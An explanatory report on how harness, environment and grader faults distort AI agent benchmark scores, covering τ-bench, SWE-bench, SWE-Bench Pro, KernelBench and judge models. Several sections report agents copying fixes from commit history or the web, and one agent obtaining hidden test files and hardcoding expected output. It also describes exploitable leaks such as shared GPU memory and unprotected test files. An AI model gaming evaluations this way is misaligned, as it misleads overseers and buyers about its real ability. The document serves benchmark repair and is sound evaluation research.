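# Harness and grader faults in AI agent evaluations, and how shared infrastructure spreads them

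## How an agent evaluation turns a run into a score

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that acts over many steps through tools such as a shell, a web browser or a database. Developers, buyers and governments measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks together with software that sets up each task, runs the agent, grades what it did and stores the result. An error in any of those jobs can change the published score even though the agent is the same. Many benchmarks also share parts of their software, so a single defect can change several scores that look independent.

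### One return request, from task file to leaderboard

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a set of customer-service tasks built at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. Tau stands for tool, agent and user. The retail part has 115 tasks set in an invented shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who has bought a water bottle, a pet bed and an office chair.

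The task starts as a short file in two parts, and the agent sees neither. The first part is an instruction for whoever plays the customer, Mei Davis. She wants to return the bottle and exchange the bed and the chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. She is in debt, sad and very brief. The second part is the reference solution, meaning the answer, patch or action sequence that the benchmark's authors treat as correct. Here it consists of one database change, which returns the bottle and refunds her credit card, and two figures that the agent has to tell her, 54.04 and 41.64.

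The agent acts on an environment, which can be a container (an isolated miniature computer), a website, a database or a simulated user. This task has a database and a simulated user. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 played the customer and was shown the instruction and the conversation, but not the agent's tool calls. Its replies vary from run to run, but the same database call on the same data always has the same effect.

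The model under test also needs a scaffold, which is a program that gives it prompts and tools and runs it in a loop. In the main τ-bench scaffold, the system prompt is the shop's policy, and at each turn the model either writes to the customer or calls one of 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. The policy lets a customer return or exchange a delivered order only once, so the customer in this task can't do both. A competent agent looks up the order, works out that the return is worth 54.04 and the exchange 41.64, tells her so, waits for her to confirm, and processes the return of the bottle. The episode ends when the simulated customer sends a stop signal or the agent reaches the limit of 30 actions.

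The grader then decides whether the run succeeded. It can be a set of tests, a comparison of strings or states, or a judge model (a language model that marks the work). The τ-bench grader multiplies the results of two checks, each worth 0 or 1, so failing either one gives the whole run a 0. One check compares the final database with the database that the reference solution produces. The other searches the agent's messages for the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The grader does not check the rest of the conversation or which records the agent looked up.

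This only works if each instruction allows exactly one correct final database. To achieve this, Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction, then repeatedly ran an agent on it, read the run and reworded the instruction. They then ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved.

The harness is the code that sets up the tasks, starts the agent, calls the grader and records the outcome. (Some writers call the scaffold an "agent harness".) It repeats the procedure for all 115 tasks, usually several times each. A task with c successes in n trials contributes c/n, and the headline score is the average over tasks. Yao and colleagues also report a stricter figure, pass^k, the chance that k trials of the same task all succeed. They estimate it as the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials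 out of n. Six successes in eight trials give a task 0.75 on the ordinary measure and 15/70, about 0.21, on pass^k at k = 4. The choice of formula therefore matters a great deal even when nothing has broken. GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 paper, scored 61.2% on the retail tasks by the ordinary average and under 25% by pass^k at k = 8.

The average then goes into a leaderboard. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harness that runs a benchmark and updates a public table with one command. In one row of its *TAU-bench Airline* page, a tool-calling scaffold using OpenAI's o4-mini at high reasoning effort has an accuracy of 56.00% and a cost of $11.36, from a single run. The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks, so the agent succeeded on 28, and each task is worth two percentage points.

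The row includes the scaffold's name because the score depends on both the model and the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues ran the same models in a purpose-built scaffold and in a general one on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the computations in research papers. The purpose-built scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons.

The row should be backed by a transcript of every run, which is a record of the agent's messages and actions. Some papers call it a trajectory. Each entry in Sierra's *𝜏-Bench leaderboard* links to the experiment data, the complete transcripts and the code. Good records also make re-grading possible, which means scoring a saved transcript with different grading code without running the agent again. Re-grading saves most of the cost, but it works only if the record contains what the new grader has to inspect. For example, a grader that compares databases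 needs the final database, or enough of the tool calls to rebuild it.

### Inspect's three parts

Few people write all this from nothing. They use a framework, a general harness on which authors can build many benchmarks. A prominent one is UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, which the British government's AI testing body develops with Meridian Labs. An evaluation in Inspect has three parts:

- The dataset is a table of samples. Each has an input, which is the prompt, and a target, which is the ideal answer or some guidance for grading.
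- The solver produces an answer for each sample. It may be one call to a model or a complete agent that uses tools over many turns.
- The scorer is Inspect's name for the grader.

The Mei Davis file would be a row of the dataset, the scaffold and its conversation loop would be the solver, and the two checks would be the scorer.

One example in Inspect's documentation is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the agent has to find a secret string, the flag, on a prepared machine. The dataset holds the challenges. The solver is a built-in agent loop with a shell and Python, running in a container, with three attempts at an answer and a limit of 30 messages. The scorer passes the run if the flag appears anywhere in the submitted answer. The whole definition takes about a dozen lines because the framework supplies the loop, the container handling, the text match and the log. Inspect also comes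 with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, many of which are ports, or re-implementations of benchmarks first written in other code.

### Why an agent test has more places to fail

HellaSwag, another example in the Inspect documentation, is simpler. Each question describes an everyday situation and offers several continuations, one of them right. The solver sends the question to the model once, and the scorer compares the letter in the reply with the letter in the answer key. There is little to check beyond whether the key is right and whether the code finds the letter in the reply.

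Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, trace the difference to an agent benchmark's complex set-up, which includes an environment and tools as well as a prompt, and to its unstructured outcomes, such as code, edited files and free text. For the Mei Davis score to be right, the database must hold nothing left over from the previous task, and the tools must work as described. The simulated customer must follow the instruction and not stop early, the policy must be included in the prompt, and the action limit must be high enough for a careful agent to finish. Somebody must also have decided whether a container crash counts as the agent's failure, and whether a run counts if a judge model grades it and returns no usable verdict. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* leaves runs without a usable verdict out of the average.

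Errors also carry forward. A bad tool reply at the third step changes every step after it, and someone who sees only the final score can't tell it from poor judgement by the model.

A harness that accidentally left the policy out of the agent's prompt could still produce a believable score. Yao and colleagues removed the policy deliberately, to see how much the models relied on it. GPT-4o's score on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, a drop that would be easy to notice. On the retail tasks it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which would be a believable score for a slightly weaker model.

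Newer versions have more parts. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has 30 tools of its own, including one that toggles airplane mode on a mock phone. A task there can combine up to five kinds of check: the database comparison, the search for required information, tests of the final state (such as whether the phone is connected), plain-language statements about the conversation, and a search for each action in the reference solution. These checks allow fairer grading of more varied work, but they also add code that has to be right.

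### Wrong verdicts and invalid tasks

A false pass is a run recorded as a success even though the task was not done. Suppose the agent returns the water bottle without asking Mei Davis to confirm. That breaks the shop's policy, but the grader still gives a 1 because the database and the two figures are correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

A false fail is a run recorded as a failure although the agent did the task, or although nobody could have done it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* has a case from τ²-bench in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the reference solution, and failed. (The airline might side with the grader.)

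Some false passes come from reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score from the grader without doing the intended task. Others, like the unconfirmed return, happen without reward hacking.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu et al.) adds two more terms for the conditions a score must meet to measure what it is meant to measure. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test. If the instruction for Mei Davis did not specify which payment method she prefers, the simulated customer might choose differently from run to run, and a capable agent could fail by chance.

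Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. A grader that only searches the agent's message for "41.64" lacks this validity, because it would also accept a message saying that the exchange would *not* save 41.64.

Task faults and grader faults need different repairs. Better grading code can't fix a task that is missing a fact, and even a flawless task produces unreliable scores if the grader accepts the wrong answer.

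### Parts that many benchmarks share

The τ-bench tasks now run in more than one harness. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs the airline set in its own harness. Harbor, a framework with its own task format, has *tau3-bench* (2026), a port of a later edition with 375 tasks in four domains. The Harbor team maintains the port and ran parity tests, which check that a port gives about the same scores as the original. Task formats also move between frameworks. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's list of evaluations for Inspect includes Harbor task sets alongside Inspect's own.

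A shared fault is one defect in a component that several benchmarks, models or laboratories use. How far it could reach depends on the layer:

- Framework: an error in how Inspect ends a run or computes an average could affect any of its 200-odd evaluations, for every model that anyone tests with them.
- Grading code: a text-matching function that trips over the comma in "1,000" would misgrade every benchmark that calls it, and every project that has copied it.
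- Task format: a wrong assumption in the software that reads the format could damage all the task sets written in it, whatever their subject.
- Environment image (the saved file system from which containers start): a missing package or a leftover file would be there for every task, and every laboratory, that starts from that image.
- Judge model: a bias in one widely used judge could tilt results on all the benchmarks it grades, and it could change without warning, since Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap a model's weights behind an unchanged name.
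- Contractor: a firm that writes or checks tasks for several clients could repeat one misunderstanding in datasets that have no code in common.

Agent evaluations have other layers too. For example, the τ²-bench experiments and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard both call models through a library called LiteLLM.

### What people do with the scores

Scores are most visible in product announcements. Sierra says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Qwen have all reported τ-bench results when releasing models. Software teams use private evaluations to decide whether to move to a new model and to catch changes that worsen an agent. Buyers also rely on scores. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide from NIST, the US standards institute, in January 2026, treats well-run evaluations as an input to procurement decisions.

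Safety decisions also rely on this infrastructure. Inspect's collection includes the UK AI Security Institute's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a port of capture-the-flag tasks that Google DeepMind uses to test for dangerous hacking skills. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, evaluators used Inspect to run nine models ten times on each of 71 private cybersecurity tasks, for a total of 6,390 runs. Results like these help developers and governments judge whether a model is safe to release and with what restrictions. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, regulators are giving more weight to independent tests before deployment.

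Whether false passes or false fails do more harm depends on what the evaluation is for. A company that picks a customer-service agent because of false passes ends up with an agent that cannot do the job. In a test for dangerous skills, false fails are the greater concern, because a broken container can make a capable model look harmless.

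## Task set-ups that cannot be solved or that give the answer away

A fault in the environment can make a task invalid in two ways. If something the task requires is missing or broken, nobody can solve the task, and every failure is a false fail. If the answer is somewhere the agent can reach, the agent can get a false pass without having the ability being tested. Better tests of the finished work won't reveal this second fault, because a copied answer is usually correct.

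### Tasks that nobody can solve

One cause of unsolvable tasks is a mismatch of software versions. Suppose a task asks for a program that uses a charting library, and the container has an old release. If the agent writes for the current release, the program crashes, although a careful agent could have checked which version was installed. But if the old release lacks a function that the task requires, no agent can pass. Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark authors to state the correct versions in the prompt.

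Tasks that depend on a web service can fail because the service is down or because of its rate limit, the number of requests it accepts in a given period. In the WebArena benchmark, agents carry out errands on purpose-built websites. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that rate limits on these sites kept agents from completing tasks. Rate limits probably affect some agents more than others, since an agent that checks several pages before acting reaches the limit sooner than one that guesses. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the harness detect interruptions and stop the evaluation. Otherwise it counts the refused requests as ordinary failures.

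Tasks that rely on live websites can also break over time. If somebody later edits the fact a task depends on, the stored answer becomes wrong, so the checklist includes an item on freezing the environment at release.

The reference solution can also be wrong from the start, so that an agent with the right answer fails. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier analyses showing that annotation errors significantly distorted measured performance on BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix, also had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the company created the Verified edition in 2024 to deal with them.

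A fairly easy way to check for impossible tasks is to run the reference solution through the harness. If the known answer fails, something is wrong with the task or the grader. This will catch a missing package, but it can miss a rate limit, because a reference solution goes straight to the answer and makes few requests. Zhu and colleagues also suggest looking for odd patterns in pilot runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut.

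### Reference results in GPU memory

KernelBench tests whether agents can write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The harness runs the agent's kernel and a reference kernel on the same inputs and compares the results. According to Zhu and colleagues, who credit the discovery to Lange and colleagues, the harness did not clear the reference results from the GPU's memory. A kernel that read beyond its own share of memory could copy the correct result and pass the comparison without computing anything.

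Two checklist items would prevent this: authors should clear all leftover data before a new task starts, and keep the agent fully isolated from the reference results. Full isolation is hard to achieve when the agent's code and the reference code run on the same processor.

### Fixes in the repository's history

Evaluators have measured a similar leak in SWE-bench much more closely. Each SWE-bench task takes a bug that a public project has already fixed, restores the code to its state before the fix, and gives the agent the bug report. The project uses Git, which stores every saved change, called a commit, in a hidden folder next to the code. Restoring the old files does not delete the later commits from that folder, so the agent can read the fix there unless someone removes those commits.

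SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor from the data company Scale AI, has the same weakness. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the tasks come from pairs of consecutive commits in which the second makes a failing test pass. The reference solution is therefore the next commit after the agent's starting point.

The best-known case involves IQuest-Coder-V1, an open coding model from IQuestLab, whose developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the commit history. According to a blog review, aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the developers had used outdated container images that still held the later commits. They reran the model in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%.

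SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so 81.4% is 407 successes. About 100 of these were copied, but the corrected score is only 26 tasks lower. The model could apparently solve most of the copied tasks without help, though the comparison is rough because scores vary between runs.

IQuestLab had also published its transcripts. A Hacker News commenter took this as a reason to assume an honest mistake that newcomers to benchmarking could easily make.

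### How much the leak is worth

In May 2026 the data company Datacurve published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve found that the containers included the full Git history, which contained the fix, and marked passes as "CHEATED" when they came from reading the answer.

The most detailed measurements come from Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting on SWE-Bench Pro, without knowing which runs had passed. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix rather than working it out. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of runs and searched the repository's history for it in 9%.

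Jain then reran the models with both routes closed. The stricter harness removed the history until grading time and blocked all network access except to a list of package registries, the sites programmers install libraries from.

| Model | SWE-bench Multilingual, open → sealed | SWE-Bench Pro, open → sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% → 76.1% | fell by under 1 point |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% → 82.0% | 87.1% → 73.0% |
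| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 79.2% → 71.6% | 74.7% → 54.0% |

The leak hardly changed the older model's score, so it distorted comparisons more than a uniform bonus would have. On the Multilingual set, which draws on projects in several programming languages, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points in the open harness and by 6 in the sealed one. Sealing the harness therefore removed more than half of the apparent progress between the two models. Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth place to last among the 18 model settings that Jain lists.

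As with IQuest-Coder-V1, the share of copied answers is a poor measure of how much the score was inflated. Copied fixes made up about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points on SWE-Bench Pro, but sealing the harness lowered the score by only 14 points, because the agent often looked up answers it could have worked out.

There are some reasons to be cautious about these figures. The sealed harness also cuts agents off from documentation and other legitimate help, so part of the fall may not be due to copying. The share of copied fixes depends on the AI auditor's judgement. Jain also notes that telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to find the answer. Cursor has its own benchmark, built from non-public code, and could benefit if public ones look unreliable, though its own model had the largest fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

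### Repairs, and copies without them

The SWE-bench maintainers have removed the later commits from their environment images, and Jain mentions a further clean-up in early 2026. But repairing the official images doesn't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Cursor's copies predated the fix, and IQuestLab's images were also out of date.

SWE-Bench Pro has been repaired less consistently. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, found agents using both the repository's history and the network when it began testing models on the benchmark in the Harbor framework. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a version in which the agent sees a repository with a single commit and cannot reach GitHub, which hosts most of these projects. CAIS also sent patches to Harbor, but warns that the official Harbor images may still have the leak.

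With these fixes in place, CAIS ran GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. The model scored 54.7%, compared with the 57.7% OpenAI had reported. The leak could explain the gap, but so could many ordinary differences between the two set-ups.

Cleaning the history is not enough on its own. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that after engineers at Poolside, a developer of coding models, had cleaned the local repositories, an agent went looking for the project and its fix on GitHub. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a stricter set-up, in which the research institute removes all history after the original bug report and allows no network access.

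### Artificial Analysis changes its test

Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, launched a Coding Agent Index in May 2026 with three component tests, including a version of SWE-Bench Pro. In June the firm replaced that test with DeepSWE, a benchmark by Datacurve, which had criticised SWE-Bench Pro in an audit the month before. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists the change but gives no reason for it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm made the change because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

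With the change, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Code with a newer model, Fable 5, took first place with 77.

Removing the copying can't be the only change behind the new order. The Decoder gives GPT-5.5's old score on SWE-Bench Pro as 31. The index is now an equal-weight average of three tests. If it was then too, and the other two scores stayed the same, the 11-point rise in the average means the component that changed rose 33 points, from 31 to about 64. Closing a leak can lower the scores of agents that used it, but it can't double an agent's score on the same tasks.

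DeepSWE differs from SWE-Bench Pro in several ways. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that DeepSWE has 113 problems in five languages, drawn from private code, and that its prompts are brief where SWE-Bench Pro's are detailed. Its solutions also require around 5.5 times as many lines of code. The different tests may matter a lot too, since OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after finding faults in the benchmark's tests and task descriptions. GPT-5.5 may have gained because its rivals could no longer copy answers, because the new tasks suit it, or because the old tests had rejected some of its correct work. To isolate the effect of the leak, an evaluator has to run the same tasks with and without access to the history, as Jain did.

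DeepSWE was also in the index only briefly before Artificial Analysis replaced it in October 2026 with FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition.

### One set-up script, many tasks

A wrong reference answer normally spoils one task, but faults in the set-up tend to affect more because authors use one script to prepare hundreds of environments. For each task, the script fetches a repository, resets it to the right commit, installs the software and saves an image. If it leaves the later commits in place, every task it builds will contain them. Similarly, WebArena's tasks share a set of websites, and KernelBench's harness manages GPU memory for every kernel it tests.

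Evaluators can shrink the margin of error on an average score by adding tasks or repeating runs. Neither step corrects the inflation from a leak that every task shares, and the narrower margin makes the inflated score look more trustworthy.

A repair can reach as many tasks as the fault did. CAIS sealed the histories of all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro by changing the containers' shared recipe. It then had to rebuild the images, which took up 2.3 terabytes. The size of that rebuild may be one reason old copies stay in use.

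A fault can be present in many tasks but change few results. The containers in Jain's study came with their histories, yet Opus 4.8 searched them for the fix in only 9% of runs, and the leaks barely changed Opus 4.6's scores. Someone who had tested the set-up only with older models could reasonably have concluded that nothing was wrong.

### Is it cheating to search the history?

Human developers who get a bug report often search the project's history to see when the bug appeared or how colleagues fixed a similar one. Many would also check whether a newer release already fixes it, and copying that fix would be sensible engineering. If the instructions don't forbid it, an agent that does the same has arguably done what it was told.

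The developer who first fixed the bug could read the commits from before the bug report but could not look up the fix, because it didn't exist yet. Later commits are available only because the benchmark task was built afterwards. SWE-bench's own repair is based on this distinction, as is the clean-up at Superconductor, which deletes later commits and keeps earlier ones so that the task still resembles real work. Cursor and CAIS hide the whole history, which is safer but also removes some legitimate evidence about the code.

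Datacurve's label, "CHEATED", implies that the agent is at fault. Wang and colleagues classify the problem as a flaw in benchmark design, "answers shipped with the test". Either way, the score mixes the ability to fix bugs with the ability to find existing fixes. Wang and colleagues' description seems more useful for repairing benchmarks, since benchmark designers can remove an answer far more reliably than they can predict which models will look for it.

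Some behaviour is harder to defend as ordinary engineering. Jain describes an agent that obtained the hidden test files and wrote the expected error message directly into its code. Another case falls in between. The task came from a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing tool, but the image contained a copy of jq from after the fix, so the agent tried to reproduce the bug and couldn't. It worked out that somebody had already solved the problem, and was then more inclined to search for the solution.

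Jain argues that benchmark authors should decide which behaviour they want to measure and build the harness around it, since some tests are meant to show how well an agent uses a project's history or the web. Artificial Analysis now allows internet access on FrontierCode and scores any attempt that looked up the original fix as zero. For Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks in the same index, it instructs its judge model to "judge what the agent obtained, not where it connected". An agent may read a library's documentation, but it fails if it fetches the reference solution, even if it rewrites it. An agent that searches for the solution, finds nothing and does the work itself still passes.

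This keeps the task realistic, but the score then depends on a judge model reading each transcript correctly. Two scores reported under the same benchmark name can also come from different tests, one with the history and the web open and one with both closed. Readers can compare them only if the evaluators say which rules they used.

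## Graders that pass wrong work or fail correct work

Even when a task is solvable and the agent can't access the answer, the score is only as reliable as the grader. No grader checks everything an agent did, and each type misses different things.

### Unit tests that miss bad fixes

A unit test runs one part of a program on a chosen input and checks the result. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that SWE-bench uses two sets of unit tests. One set fails on the buggy code and should pass once the agent has fixed the bug. The other passes before the fix and should still pass afterwards, to show that the agent hasn't broken unrelated code. The agent's code has to pass both sets, and the agent doesn't see either. The project's own developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix and had no reason to anticipate the mistakes an AI agent might make.

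One task concerns seaborn, a charting library, whose curve-fitting function could not handle missing data. The tests only use data in which both x and y have missing values. An agent from IBM removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the two lists then had different lengths. This fix passed the tests, but the function still fails when only x has a missing value.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for such cases. They had GPT-4o write more tests for the tasks, then ran these on both the reference solutions and the agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When a patch and the reference solution behaved differently, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests were at fault. They found 36 tasks with weak tests across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. On those tasks,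 28.4% of the passing patches in Lite and 15.7% in Verified were wrong.

Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the code that SWE-bench's harness uses to read test results. The code takes test names from a text log, and it often got them wrong when an entry ran over several lines. As a result, more than half of the tasks had errors in their lists of required tests. Repairing the code exposed 79 false passes in Verified, almost as many as the 92 exposed by the new tests. Using both the new tests and the repaired code, they counted 345 false passes, 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified.

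The corrections changed 18 of 44 places on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on the Verified one, as of December 2024. Amazon's Q Developer agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of the devlo agent at 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo lost three, which left both at 53.6%. Scores in the Verified top ten fell by only 0.6 to 1.4 points, so places changed mostly because the entries were close together. The new rankings include both repairs, so they don't isolate the effect of the weak tests.

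The 36 tasks are a minimum because the method finds a weakness only if GPT-4o writes a test that exposes it. The method also needs a patch that has already passed, so it could cover only about 75% of Lite and 82% of Verified.

### Unit tests that reject good fixes

OpenAI found the opposite fault in the same benchmark when it examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation detail, in 26 they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the other seven had assorted problems.

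In one of the 49, the task is to make a diagram tool in pylint, a code checker, read Python's type hints. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function from the original developers' solution. The description never mentions that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests start. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original developers fixed three bugs together. The tests check all three fixes, but the description mentions only one of the bugs.

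The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, though The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applied it to the whole benchmark. OpenAI had picked out tasks that o3 often failed, which is where false fails should be most common. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362. An audit of tasks that a model tends to fail is also unlikely to find many false passes, while UTBoost can't find false fails because it starts from patches that passed. SWE-bench Verified has both faults, even though 93 professional developers had helped to screen its tasks.

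Over-strict tests can also reward memory. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, needs a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning shows it remembered roughly which Django release had introduced the parameter. A model that had never seen Django's release notes could have written an equally good fix and failed.

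### Two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, on whose 731 public tasks the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 it withdrew the recommendation after an audit, which it describes in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the task descriptions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways:

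- AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times over, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before they read the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's headline estimate of about 30% lies between those of the two reviews. OpenAI also reports that the reviews overlapped on the kind of fault in 74% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure how often they agreed that a task was broken. The engineers often chose several kinds of fault for one task. The reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

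Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. Since the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, it may have missed tasks on which bad work passes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post by someone who independently audited the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. This range is lower than OpenAI's figure for broken tasks, but the two are compatible because a task with low-coverage tests is broken but still solvable.

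An agent can therefore still pass a broken task. The top score on SWE-Bench Pro, 80.3%, represents 587 passes. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of those passes came from broken tasks. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, the minimum is 56. Loose tests could account for some of these passes, and copied or remembered fixes for others. Because old scores can also include passes on broken tasks, dividing them by the 70% of tasks that are sound doesn't correct them.

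### Random inputs and end-to-end tests

Another way to test code is fuzz testing, which runs the code and a trusted version on many randomly generated inputs and compares the outputs. It works only if the inputs vary in ways that could expose a fault. Zhu and colleagues give the example of relu, a function that turns every negative number into zero. If all the random inputs are negative, the right output is always zero, and the test doesn't check how the code handles positive numbers.

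KernelBench has a less obvious version of this problem. Its generator varies the numbers in each input but not the input's shape or memory layout, so a kernel that works for only one shape can pass. Zhu and colleagues re-examined kernels published by Lange and colleagues and found that the benchmark overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, uses end-to-end tests, which go through a whole application as a user would. Zhu and colleagues found that its set-up did not protect the test files from the agent, so an agent could score 100% without completing any job. This figure is an upper limit based on what the harness allowed, whereas the KernelBench figure comes from kernels that an AI system actually wrote.

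### Matching text

String matching compares the agent's answer with a stored one. If the match must be exact, the grader can reject a correct answer written in a different format. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Kydlíček and Gandenberger in which hidden assumptions about answer formats lowered measured performance by 5.3%.

Many benchmarks therefore use substring matching, which checks only whether the stored answer appears in the reply. This accepts more phrasings, but it also accepts a reply that contains the right answer among wrong ones. WebArena's grader ignores extra text in this way. For tasks whose correct answer is "N/A", WebArena also uses a judge model that accepts an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena overstates performance by 1.4–5.2%. They attribute the 5.2% figure to string matching in one place, but their fuller account includes the judge model,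 so string matching may not explain all of it.

τ-bench has a few tasks of this kind too. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the stored answer is text copied straight from the shop's or airline's database. An agent that printed the entire database would pass them.

### Comparing the final state

A state comparison, such as τ-bench's check of the final database, gives the same result whether an agent correctly decided to change nothing or did nothing at all.

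In 19 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, apply the rules and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that only returns empty responses passes all of these tasks. It scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored about 35%. Only 6% of the retail tasks have this weakness.

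Repeating the runs makes the comparison worse, because a real agent's score on the stricter pass^k measure falls as k grows. The do-nothing agent never varies, so it would still score 38% at any k.

The impossible tasks may also help explain why GPT-4o's score fell much more on the airline tasks than on the retail ones when Yao and colleagues removed the policy from its prompt. Without the policy, it would have had little reason to refuse.

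State comparison also ignores how the agent reached the final state. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a judge model looked for procedural errors, such as inventing a policy or taking a harmful action that the task did not require. Runs counted as successes only if they also passed these checks. GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%, Kimi-K2's from 61% to 27%, and a Mistral model's from 68% to 16%. The Mistral model scored higher than Kimi-K2 on the final state alone, but lower once procedure counted. The researchers checked 150 of the judge's assessments by hand and agreed with 89.3% of them. With that level of agreement, the judge's mistakes probably can't explain drops this large, though the size of the drops also depends on which procedural errors one counts as failures.

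The comparison can also fail correct work. OSWorld tests agents that operate a desktop computer, and some of its Chrome tasks use live websites. The grader finds the relevant part of a page by its position and labels in the page's code. When the sites changed their layouts and URLs, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks broke. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered the score of the best open-source agent on those tasks by 28 points.

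### Judge models

A judge model can recognise a correct solution that the benchmark's designers didn't anticipate, which is hard to do with fixed tests. But it also makes mistakes, and its error rate depends on the agent being graded.

Suppose an agent really completes a share p of its tasks, and the judge accepts a share f of the failures and rejects a share r of the successes. The reported score is then

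p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows that f and r differ between agents, which means that grader errors can put agents in the wrong order. If both rates were the same for every agent, the errors would compress the differences between agents but preserve their order. The paper compares 15 automatic evaluators, 14 of them based on language models, with experts' verdicts on runs by web agents. One GPT-4o judge accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on the agent. If two agents each completed 40% of their tasks and the judge recognised every success, those two rates would give them scores of 42.8% and 50.7%.

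On the same tasks, all 15 evaluators tended to accept more failures from stronger agents, perhaps because a good agent's failures look more like successes. Most also missed more of the stronger agents' successes. The overall rates are harder to interpret because evaluators are also more lenient on easier tasks. On average, they accepted 12.4% of failures on tasks no other agent had solved and 23–26% on tasks at least one other had solved. Weaker agents fail more of these easier tasks, which can hide the advantage stronger agents get.

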